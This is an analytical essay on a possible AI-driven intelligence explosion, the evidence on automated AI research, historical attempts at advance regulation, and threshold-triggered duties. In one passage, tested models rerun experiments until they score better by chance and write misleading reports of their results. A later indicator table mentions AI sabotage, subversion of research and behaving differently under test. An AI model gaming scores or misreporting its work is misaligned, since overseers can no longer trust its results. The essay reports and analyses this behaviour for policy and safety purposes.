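# Designing checks, balances and incentives for AI before an intelligence explosion

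## What an intelligence explosion is, and the case for making rules before one

An intelligence explosion is a large acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), driven by AI itself, that compresses years of advances into months or less. The idea is based on recursive self-improvement, in which people use AI systems to build better AI systems, which then help to build better ones. Self-improvement is "full" when humans no longer take part. It might lead to superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual work. Nobody knows whether an intelligence explosion will happen, but one could happen faster than governments can normally make laws. Researchers, companies and governments have therefore begun to propose rules, oversight bodies and incentives to put in place beforehand, and have adopted a few of them.

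I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that an ultraintelligent machine would lead to an "intelligence explosion". He defined such a machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so it could design machines better than itself. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Even so, he thought human survival depended on building one early.

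Good's argument doesn't establish that machines that "could design better machines" would lead to an "explosion". A machine might improve on itself but gain less with each round, or take longer over each one, so that progress gradually slows. Whether that would happen depends on the size of the gains and the time each round takes, and for most of the sixty years since Good wrote, researchers had almost nothing to measure.

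### The feedback loop

Chan, Winter and colleagues set out the present form of the argument in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). The group includes the academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They concentrate on software because new chips need years of manufacturing and construction, whereas a developer can put a better AI system to work on research and development (R&D) almost at once. AI systems add research labour, which leads to better algorithms, data and training methods. These produce AI systems that are more capable or cheaper to run, which add still more labour.

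The workforce could be very large from the start. Compute limits its size, meaning the hardware and processing time a developer uses to train and run its systems. OpenAI can generate on the order of ten trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, and on one benchmark of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on jobs of up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by the tokens used per job gives the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues allow a factor of ten either way. By comparison, leading AI companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would need no more compute to run than today's do, which may be optimistic.

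Whether all this labour makes progress accelerate depends on how quickly discoveries get harder to find. Write A for the quality of AI software and E for the effective amount of research labour. Chan and colleagues borrow an equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as software improves. After full automation the labour is AI, so E rises in proportion to A. Substituting this into the equation and dividing by A shows that the growth rate of software quality is proportional to A^(λ−β). The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r. If r is above 1, each improvement raises the growth rate, so progress accelerates. If r is exactly 1, growth is steady, and if r is below 1, growth slows.

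Ho and Whitfill, whose estimates the group uses, found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. Averaging across the subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With those values, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by 31%, so the next doubling takes only 76% as long. Software advances currently double training efficiency, the capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute, about every 4.5 months. If each later doubling shortened at that rate, nine doublings would take about 17 months. Progress would then be more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth of progress at the present pace would take about five weeks.

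The 17 months is only a rough estimate. The 90% credible intervals for r in the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two include values below 1, at which progress would fade. The average λ also looks too high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of discovery by about 2.6, even though in practice researchers duplicate one another's work. Chan and colleagues note that compute grew quickly over the same years, so the estimates may credit labour with gains that compute made possible. If both λ and β were half as large, r would be unchanged but the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months. Other errors tend to make the estimate too long rather than too short. For example, most estimates of r leave out the improvements that developers make to a model after its initial training.

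### What could slow it down

Diminishing returns are already inside r. The equation ignores compute and data altogether, and both might matter more.

Researchers test ideas by running experiments, which need chips. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot produce an intelligence explosion, because millions of automated researchers would be waiting for the same chips. If small experiments reliably predict what works at large scale, the supply of chips limits progress less. Some predictions from very small experiments already work. Chan and colleagues consider it an open question how far this method extends, and think answering it requires data from inside the companies.

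Training data is scarcer in some fields than in others. The supply of internet text will probably grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress past 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers have got round this by having models generate their own attempts and learn from automatic checks on whether the attempts succeeded. This method suits AI research quite well, because an agent can change some code, run it and see whether a score goes up. It suits biology less well, because feedback has to come from slow, expensive laboratory work.

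Tasks that are hard to automate can also limit the speedup. If AI takes over nine-tenths of a job and a person still has to do the last tenth, the job can go at most ten times faster, however fast the AI is. Davidson and colleagues, using a theoretical model that covers hardware as well as software, found that sufficiently rapid automation could set off an explosion despite these bottlenecks. Nobody has good data on which tasks will remain hard to automate.

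Some steps take time. A large training run can last three months or more, though developers can also keep improving a model they already have, or reach the same capability with less training. Luuk (2026) makes this argument most fully in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. Luuk simulated agents that make discoveries by testing hypotheses, where a more intelligent agent chooses better hypotheses but cannot shorten a test. Even an agent that always chose the best available hypothesis needed 902 units of time in a slow, physical setting, compared with 9.4 in a digital one where each test took a hundredth as long. This seems a strong reason to doubt that a superintelligence would transform medicine or manufacturing in a week. It is a weaker objection to the feedback loop itself, because AI research is mostly digital work, and Luuk accepts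 that the bottleneck is weakest there.

### How far automation has gone

The arithmetic of r applies only after full automation, so it matters a great deal how close that is. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, is a frontier developer, a company that trains AI systems at or near the highest existing level of capability. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that AI systems' share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer contributed eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but cautions that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

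Code output is an input to progress, and METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, tried to measure progress itself. Its staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026 and interviewed about fifteen employees. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives METR's main finding that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation and found no bottleneck holding progress back. It also understood that AI could not yet make major contributions, entirely on its own, to the most important parts of training a model.

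The range around "twice as fast" is wide. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the pace before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, based on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Other ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. It might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because rivals tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot retrace the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October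 2026* (2026).

The results are quite different when AI is asked to do research alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, reports a test in which two models had to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The human technique teaches a model from its own past mistakes. Each AI model got 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and a strong existing method to beat. After the testers adjusted for slower training, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved no real gain. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until they got a better score by chance, and both wrote misleading reports of their results. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that evidently remembered the published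 technique, did better but still fell short of it.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, thinks results like these show what the benchmarks miss. Developers train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, and the models have become good at those. They are not as good at choosing which hypothesis is worth testing or noticing that an approach has failed. Salvaggio's main evidence is an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, who gave AI agents the research questions from unpublished human papers and asked the researchers who wrote them to grade the results. The agents handled the engineering but failed at most of the rest of the work.

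These findings conflict less than they seem to. METR studied a company in which people and AI work together, and Epoch AI studied AI by itself. AI that writes the code and runs the experiments could double a company's pace without ever having a good research idea. So the acceleration is probably real, but the loop is not yet closed. It is hard to judge from either study how long it will stay open. Owen and Bye call AI "far from automating AI R&D", but they also describe recent progress as exceptionally fast, and the two models they tested without prior knowledge of the answer are no longer the newest. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if the acceleration METR found compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. But a single doubling is weak evidence about whether the pace will double again.

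AI researchers disagree about what automating AI research would lead to. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected AI to progress from coding assistant to autonomous developer of AI, but academics were more sceptical than people at frontier companies that explosive growth would follow. Company researchers see unreleased systems, which counts in favour of their view, but they also work in places where belief in rapid progress is part of the culture. The sample is small and partly self-selected (182 people received invitations), and the interviews took place before most of the acceleration that METR measured.

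### Why act beforehand

None of this shows that an explosion is coming. The case for preparing needs only a serious chance of one, together with these premises:

1. An intelligence explosion would move faster than institutions can make rules.
2. Some useful measures are available only before it begins.
3. Later AI systems, even aligned ones, cannot solve every problem on people's behalf.

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend. If all the premises hold, at least some rules have to be in place before an intelligence explosion.

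The premise about speed is partly arithmetic. For a major technology law, 18 months from introduction to entry into force would be quick.

| Pace of AI progress over the 18 months | Progress that passes, in years at today's pace | Doublings of training efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Today's pace throughout | 1.5 | 4 |
| Full automation on the day of introduction, then acceleration at the average values of λ and β | about 4 | about 11 |
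| Ten times today's pace throughout | 15 | 40 |

Four doublings make training 16 times as efficient, and eleven make it about 2,000 times as efficient. Forty would make it a trillion times as efficient, which suggests that progress would hit some physical limit before the bill became law. The same problem arises a little later in the middle row, where the equation yields infinite progress at about month 19. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such models break down in the limit. Still, the fifteen-year figure is a useful comparison. It is as if legislators had drafted a bill in late 2011, before the neural-network results that began the present boom, and brought it into force unchanged in late 2026.

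Legislatures can act quickly, as the US Congress did when it passed the Patriot Act, with little debate, within seven weeks of the attacks of September 11, 2001. But if AI progress sped up tenfold, seven weeks would bring more than a year's worth of progress at the earlier pace. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a decade, and that speeding up technology has the same effect as slowing down everything that does not speed up with it. As an example of a fixed schedule, it cites the US Food and Drug Administration, which must announce advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead and held a key one on a COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. In another of the paper's examples, if the Cuban missile crisis had unfolded ten times faster, it would have lasted 31 hours, and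 President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's clearest example of a measure that has to be taken before an intelligence explosion is an agreement to share power after AI overtakes human ability. While nobody knows who will lead, everyone has some reason to accept limits on the leader. Once there is a leader, its consent matters most and it has the least reason to agree, and an explosion could by then have eroded the existing checks on power. Other measures have to start early because they take years. MacAskill and Moorhouse would like to see data centres and chip production spread across several democracies, which nobody can arrange in a few months. Outsiders may also come to know less about the most capable systems. Of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly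 reserve the systems with the most advanced coding or research skills for internal use. A law that applied only when a company released a model would then not cover the systems doing the research.

The premise about later AI systems is the most contested. Many people who expect superintelligence think everything depends on alignment, because humanity loses control for good if developers fail at it, and aligned superintelligence can deal with the remaining problems if they succeed. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that many problems can wait for superintelligence, which would handle them better than anyone could now. But some problems arrive earlier. AI might help someone design a dangerous virus before it can help anyone manufacture and distribute a vaccine, because a virus spreads by itself. Early decisions also determine who gets to use superintelligence, and an aligned system that answers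 to a small group would solve that group's problems. Alignment itself is also hard to postpone, because people would have to trust a system before they could rely on its help in making systems trustworthy.

The premises together support doing something early. They give no guidance about what, and that is where an older objection comes in.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the difficulty of timing rules for a new technology in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is young, society can still change its course cheaply but cannot foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it has become slow and expensive.

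People who favour early rules on AI argue convincingly that waiting would lose leverage, but they have a much weaker answer to the objection that too little is known to write good rules. The estimates of r cannot rule out a process that fizzles out. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a set of capability tests published by METR in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Public information may be wrong too. Chan and Huamani note that METR judged Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 to have understated the acceleration under way at the time, so a legislator who relied on it would have started from too low a number. Mistaken rules can delay medical advances, and Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed power to slow research could let a government hold back every company except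 a favoured one.

With most technologies, there is a period when regulators have learned something and can still act on it. Cars were on the roads for decades before governments required seat belts, and the requirement still worked. An intelligence explosion would shorten that period. If AI progressed ten times faster than today, it would advance as far in about ten weeks as it now does in two years. A harm that takes two years to become visible would then appear only after AI had advanced much further than it would have at today's pace. Pacing, which means slowing the arrival of more capable AI without halting development, would lengthen the period, if anyone could enforce it.

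Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can find to be wrong and then correct easily. By that standard, a duty to report how much research a company has automated is a good advance rule, because it imposes little burden if no explosion comes and reduces the ignorance that makes every other rule risky. Nearly all the researchers in Field and colleagues' interviews favoured measures of this kind, but they disagreed about fixed "red lines". A duty that takes effect only when AI progress reaches a stated level also imposes fairly little burden, and Chan and colleagues recommend preparing measures in advance and activating them as evidence comes in. Such a duty works only if somebody can tell when AI has reached that level. A detailed technical standard for systems that nobody has built yet is a much worse choice.

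## What earlier attempts to regulate in advance show

Four past attempts to regulate a dangerous technology before it could do its worst harm are especially useful for comparison with AI: the Baruch Plan for atomic energy (1946), the Outer Space Treaty (1967), the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering (1975) and the ban on blinding laser weapons (1995). The Baruch Plan failed and an arms race followed. The other three produced rules that people have mostly kept, though these rules required much smaller sacrifices than the Baruch Plan would have.

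### The Baruch Plan

The physicist Leo Szilard patented the nuclear chain reaction and foresaw its use in explosives by 1934, according to the research group AI Impacts. He tried to contain the danger through secrecy, and by 1936 the British War Office had agreed to keep the patent secret. Proposals for international control came later. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and then Franklin Roosevelt in 1944 to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start negotiating before an arms race began. Bohr thought his meeting with Roosevelt had gone well, but Roosevelt had mainly concluded that Bohr might be a security risk.

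By March 1946 the US government had a detailed plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, written largely by J. Robert Oppenheimer and other consultants. They thought inspection alone would not work, so they proposed that a United Nations authority should own all the world's uranium and run every activity with a military use. The authority would spread its plants across countries, so that no country gained too much if the arrangement collapsed. The plan also relied on "denaturing", which meant treating reactor fuel to make it useless for bombs. Other scientists soon pointed out, correctly, that this was impractical.

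Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal to the UN in June 1946, made it tougher. No country could veto the punishment of violators, and the first step would be a survey of Soviet resources. The United States would hand over its own bombs only at the end. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union would have to give up its only two sources of leverage, secrecy about its progress and secrecy about its uranium, before the Americans had committed themselves to anything. The Soviet counterproposal put disarmament first. All countries would destroy their atomic weapons within three months, and each would punish its own violators. In December 1946 ten countries voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. The two arsenals grew from fewer than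 20 weapons in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan, because several causes were each probably enough to make it fail. The most basic was that inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have shown it where to bomb Soviet mines and factories. After Hiroshima, Stalin had committed to building a Soviet bomb. Most American officials expected their monopoly to last for many years, although two senior science advisers had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. There is less evidence about Soviet thinking than about American thinking, but it supports the same conclusion. Andrei Gromyko, who had presented the Soviet counterproposal, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb.

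The 2026 essay *you need to know about the baruch plan* recounts that the UN dissolved its atomic energy commission in 1952, and that the plan's eventual replacement, the International Atomic Energy Agency of 1957, had far weaker powers.

### The Outer Space Treaty

The United States proposed international checks on the testing of space objects in early 1957, months before the first satellite went up. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, which gives the text of the Outer Space Treaty with an official history, records that the Soviet Union, then testing its first intercontinental missile, refused. In July 1962 an American nuclear test in space, 400 kilometres above the Pacific, damaged or destroyed eight of the 24 satellites then in orbit.

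*Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty* (Porteous, 2025) uses declassified files to explain how the deadlock ended. President Kennedy's advisers unanimously opposed a ban on nuclear weapons in space because the United States could not detect a bomb once it was in orbit, and they did not want foreign inspectors near American spy satellites. Kennedy overruled them and asked whether the United States had to insist on inspection every time. In September 1963, a Soviet diplomat learned privately that the United States would not insist on inspection. Gromyko quickly proposed a ban in public, and a UN resolution followed in October. The Outer Space Treaty made the ban binding in 1967.

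Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could check that the other was keeping the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. In 1966 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that the country could not tell whether a satellite carried a nuclear weapon. The Johnson administration went ahead with the treaty anyway, and The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit?* quotes its reasoning. One hidden bomb would not upset the strategic balance, and a force large enough to do so would need too many weapons and too much support to conceal, so the administration needed to detect only violations on that larger scale.

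The superpowers also gave up very little. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security* describes the treaty as closing off "unattractive avenues for military competition". Both sides could still put conventional weapons in orbit and send nuclear missiles through space towards a target. In 1967 the Soviet Union tested a missile designed to carry a warhead into orbit and bring it down before it had circled the Earth. The US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said the test did not violate the treaty because the vehicle carried no warhead and did not complete an orbit. The Space Review attributes this lenient reading largely to the need for Soviet help in finishing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which mattered more. The Soviet Union deployed the missile in 1968, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The FOBS of War*.

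As far as anyone knows, no country has stationed a nuclear weapon in orbit since the Outer Space Treaty banned it in 1967. But nobody can confirm this, and in 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon, which Russia denies. Live Science's *US military confirms weapons in orbit* (2026) describes a proposed detector that could recognise a warhead from about four kilometres away after a week of observation. If it works, countries could start verifying the ban almost sixty years after agreeing to it.

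### Asilomar

Biologists had much less warning. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, found no sign that anyone had foreseen the technique of joining DNA from different organisms many years ahead. In 1972 Paul Berg's group at Stanford joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to DNA from a common gut bacterium and was about to put the result into living bacteria. Berg stopped after a colleague, Robert Pollack, objected. In 1973 a new method made it easy to combine DNA from any two organisms, and in July 1974 a committee under Berg asked scientists to voluntarily suspend some kinds of experiment.

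Everyone who was asked to observe the moratorium did so, including those who disagreed with it, though nobody was enforcing it. It lasted about seven months, until a conference at Asilomar in California replaced it with graded safety rules and a short list of experiments that nobody should do yet. The US National Institutes of Health then made the rules a condition of funding, which bound almost everyone because it paid for most of the field. Companies were free to ignore the rules but followed them too.

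Grace gives several reasons for this success. The field was small, and some of its most respected members led the effort. Many scientists feared that Congress would regulate them if they did not regulate themselves. On the last evening, a law professor explained who would be liable if an experiment hurt someone, which frightened the audience into agreeing on recommendations the next day.

Asilomar is weak evidence that advance rules prevent disasters, though, because the danger turned out to be close to non-existent. Grace asks what the precautions would have achieved if it had been real. Suppose that organisms escape from a laboratory about once a month and the precautions halve the chance of an escape. The precautions would halve the expected harm from an organism that causes a brief stomach ache, but if the first escape destroys civilisation, they would only delay that by about a month.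 Partial precautions against a superintelligence would have the same weakness if a single failure were irreversible. Several of the scientists also noticed that people tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were not, which is a reason to be careful about leaving AI developers to judge their own systems.

### Blinding lasers

Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding laser weapons in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. By 1995 the weapons were close to large-scale production. The Acronym Institute, which tracks disarmament, described models as small as a rifle that could permanently blind people up to several kilometres away. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) named eight countries with research programmes, including the United States, Russia and China. The US military had sent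 two laser systems to the Gulf War but did not use them. Human Rights Watch, which campaigned for the ban, reported that American military lawyers considered it legal to blind soldiers deliberately. The United States dropped its opposition shortly before the negotiations, and governments adopted the ban in Vienna in October 1995.

The ban covers only the use and transfer of lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. Armies may still build such weapons, and they may use other lasers to measure distances or guide bombs. The ban provides for no inspectors. *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?*, a guest post in Just Security, criticises the odd result that a laser may lawfully burn a soldier to death but not blind one. The narrow scope probably made the ban possible, because armies could keep almost everything they wanted. They have not fielded blinding lasers on any large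 scale since.

The same conference also tried to tighten the rules on landmines, which armies already owned and used in large numbers. The governments could not agree, and SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, records that only the laser rules were finished. This is the closest the four cases come to a controlled experiment, since the same governments were negotiating both sets of rules at the same conference. Landmines differed from lasers in other ways too, notably in being cheap and useful. But the laser ban would probably have been harder to get once armies had bought the weapons and trained soldiers to use them.

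People disagree about how far the laser ban can serve as a model, even for other weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* presents the ban as a model for prohibiting fully autonomous weapons before anyone deploys them. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, accepts that autonomous weapons need new rules but thinks they differ from blinding lasers in crucial ways. Crootof is probably right about the comparison, because autonomy could improve almost any weapon, and an army would lose much more by giving it up than by giving up one kind of laser.

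### The first proposals for AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, proposed a "controlled ascent" in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). An AI system that could improve itself would limit how fast it did so, which would give its programmers time to make sure its goals were still sound. A developer could build in such a limit without anyone's permission. But the limit works only if the system is already aligned well enough to respect it, and it puts the developer at a disadvantage if competitors leave it out.

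In January 2017 AI researchers met at Asilomar, which the organisers chose as a deliberate echo of the biologists' 1975 meeting there, according to You On AI Field Guide's *Asilomar AI Principles*. One of the principles the researchers endorsed held that systems designed to improve or copy themselves rapidly must be "subject to strict safety and control measures". It did not name the measures, and no one had the power to impose them, so a company could sign it without changing anything it did. The biologists had left their meeting with rules for particular experiments, and soon had a funder willing to enforce them.

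The open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, was much more specific. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It asked that the pause be public and verifiable, and that governments impose it if the companies would not. More than 30,000 people signed. No leading company paused, and no government forced one to.

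Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now supports slowing down but still thinks the letter came too early. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks what anyone would have done with the extra time. He argues that the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception, so studying their alignment was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

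This is a good argument about alignment research. The timing also supports Amodei, since a six-month pause would have ended about two years before the acceleration that METR measured. The argument is weaker as a reply to the letter as a whole, which also asked developers and outside experts to agree on shared safety protocols and asked governments to build up regulators. That work takes years and does not require a model capable of deception. If people had started it seriously in 2023, the institutions might be ready now. Amodei also runs one of the companies that would have had to stop, although that company would have to slow down under Amodei's current proposal too.

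### What separates the failure from the successes

The table compares the four cases and the 2023 letter. The warning time runs from the first clear warning to the decision on the proposed rule.

| Case | Cost of complying | How others could check | Who had to agree | Warning time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Very high: the American monopoly, the Soviet bomb project and Soviet secrecy | UN ownership of uranium and dangerous plants, with inspections | In practice, two rival powers | 12 years | Rejected |
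| Outer Space Treaty | Low: a weapon neither side much wanted | Each country's own tracking systems, which cannot identify a warhead | At first two powers, then many countries | 10 years | Apparently kept |
| Asilomar | Moderate: seven months' delay, then safety rules | No formal check at first, then conditions on funding | One small scientific field | 3 years | Kept, but the danger was not real |
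| Blinding lasers | Low: one narrow kind of weapon | No inspection | At least eight countries with research programmes | 22 years | Largely kept |
| 2023 pause letter | High: six months of progress in a commercial race | No agreed method | A handful of companies, and their rivals abroad | 58 years from Good's paper | Ignored |

Warning time does not explain which attempts succeeded. The biologists had the least warning and acted at once, while the Baruch Plan failed twelve years after Szilard's patent. The number of parties does not explain it either, since the Baruch Plan depended on only two. Governments rejected that plan even though it had the most thorough system of checks.

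How much checking an agreement needs depends on what a country could gain by cheating. The superpowers could do without inspections in space because a single hidden bomb would have changed little. A single hidden bomb programme in 1946 would have mattered far more, so the United States wanted to see everything, but the Soviet Union could not safely allow that. When complying means giving up a lot, countries are reluctant to sign, and they demand checks that other countries will not accept.

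On this point AI is much more like atomic energy than like lasers. A single hidden project could matter if an intelligence explosion gave its owner a decisive lead. Zaidi and Dafoe add that extra nuclear weapons lose much of their value once a country can retaliate after any attack, but they see no obvious level at which more capable AI stops being worth having. They also expect AI to be harder to verify than nuclear weapons, because nuclear tests and missile deployments are visible from outside. AI also already has large benefits, whereas no hospitals or factories depended on the orbital bombs that governments gave up.

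AI shares some features with the successes. Only a few companies are at the frontier, so the field is small in the sense that mattered at Asilomar, although Grace reports that the astronomer Martin Rees suspected commercial pressure would make such a consensus harder today. When Grace wrote in 2015, AI researchers rarely led the work on AI risk, which was one of the clearest differences from Asilomar. That difference is now much smaller, since Hinton and Bengio are among those warning of an intelligence explosion. AI also has a physical input that can be monitored. Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, points out that frontier AI needs large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain, which gives anyone trying to restrain it considerable leverage. Uranium played a similar role in the plans of 1946, and current treaty proposals for AI draw on the parallel.

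The sacrifice a rule requires also changes over time. A promise to keep humans in charge of AI research would have required almost no sacrifice in 2017, when AI could not do the research. It requires much more now that AI writes most of Anthropic's code. This favours making commitments early, as the contrast between lasers and landmines does. But people who make a promise because it requires little sacrifice may abandon it when that changes. In 1899 a peace conference at The Hague banned dropping explosives from balloons for five years. By the time governments came to renew the ban in 1907, powered flight was possible and several great powers refused to sign. Both sides bombed cities from the air in the First World War.

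An early rule on AI would need some way to keep parties in once they would gain by leaving. The Outer Space Treaty lets any country withdraw on a year's notice, which has been harmless because no country has wanted to leave. If AI were progressing ten times faster than today, that year would bring as much progress as a decade at the present pace, and the departing country could win the AI race before the others were free to respond.

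### How much four cases can prove

Four cases are weak evidence for a pattern. Suppose that advance rules that require little sacrifice all have the same probability of holding. If that probability were only 37%, three out of three would still hold about one time in twenty, so the usual statistical standard cannot exclude a rate that low. The evidence is weaker still because the cases are not a random sample. Historians write about the treaties that governments signed and the few grand plans they rejected, but seldom about warnings that never reached a negotiating table, so any list of cases probably makes early action look more successful than it is.

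The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* searched more widely for times when private actors had coordinated against a technological danger with little government involvement. It found only six that somewhat resembled AI development, including Asilomar, and none involved a technology that might improve itself. Such efforts seemed more likely under conditions much like Grace's, including an obvious risk, a small field and a government that looked ready to step in.

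Zaidi and Dafoe treat the Baruch Plan as a single observation, whose outcome one large accident of history could have reversed. They therefore advise learning more from how the people involved formed beliefs and reacted to one another than from the outcome. On that approach, the most useful detail may be the order of concessions in the 1946 plan, which required the Soviet Union to reveal its secrets first and the United States to give up its weapons last. Any AI agreement that took effect in stages would need a better way to decide who moves first, and finding one would be harder once one developer or country was clearly ahead.

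## Thresholds that switch duties on automatically

A threshold commitment is a promise or law under which a specified duty begins once a model or company reaches a specified level. People who doubt that AI research will speed up lose little by agreeing to one, because they expect the duty never to take effect. IFP, a think tank in Washington, argues that concrete thresholds might therefore let people with opposite forecasts agree on the same policy.

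A threshold commitment has five parts: an indicator, a way of measuring it, a trigger level, a required response, and a person or body who decides when AI has reached the level.

The circuit breakers on American stock exchanges have all five. The indicator is the S&P 500, an index of large companies' share prices, and the exchanges continuously measure how far it has fallen since the previous day's close. Trading stops for 15 minutes if the fall reaches 7%, and again if it reaches 13%, except late in the afternoon. If it reaches 20%, the market closes for the day. The exchanges and their regulator set these levels in advance, so nobody has to deliberate while prices are collapsing. In March 2020 the 7% rule stopped trading on four days.

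Regulators chose these percentages after the earlier ones failed. On 6 May 2010 prices fell within minutes to about 9% below the previous close and then largely recovered, without triggering the breakers, which started at 10% at the time. China made a different mistake in January 2016, when its new breakers stopped trading for 15 minutes at a 5% fall and for the rest of the day at 7%. Investors seem to have rushed to sell before the market shut, and the regulator suspended the rule after four trading days. An AI developer that saw a trigger coming might similarly rush to finish a training run before the duty began.

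### Choosing an indicator

Trading produces a public share price, but no equivalent number exists for the automation of AI research, so somebody has to construct one. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators, all of which have blind spots.

| Indicator | What it would miss |
|---|---|
| Scores on tests of AI research skill | Vague goals, long projects and teamwork; improvement after models reach the top score |
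| Results of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams | Trends over time, since the people taking part differ in skill |
| Share of planted sabotage that oversight catches | Whether models would attempt sabotage without instructions |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | Misbehaviour by models that recognise a test |
| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | How much of the gain came from AI; anything since the last reading |
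| Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | Gains or losses that staff misjudge |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Small decisions that add up |
| How researchers spend their time | Whether the hours spent on oversight find anything |
| Share of AI-produced work with defects | Defects that nobody has found |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Attempts that succeed in staying hidden |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Automation at a company that keeps hiring |
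| How compute is divided among activities | What the compute achieved |
| Compute's share of research spending | The cause of a change, which could be chip prices or salaries |
| List of actions AI may take without approval | Approvals that staff give without reading |

Skill tests give early warning, but a high score does not necessarily mean that research is speeding up. Falling compute needs are direct evidence of acceleration, but only after it has happened. Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend reading the indicators together. They would worry, for example, if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while its work contained more defects. This is good advice for understanding what is happening inside a company, but it is less helpful for a trigger, because the response is no longer automatic if someone has to weigh the indicators against each other.

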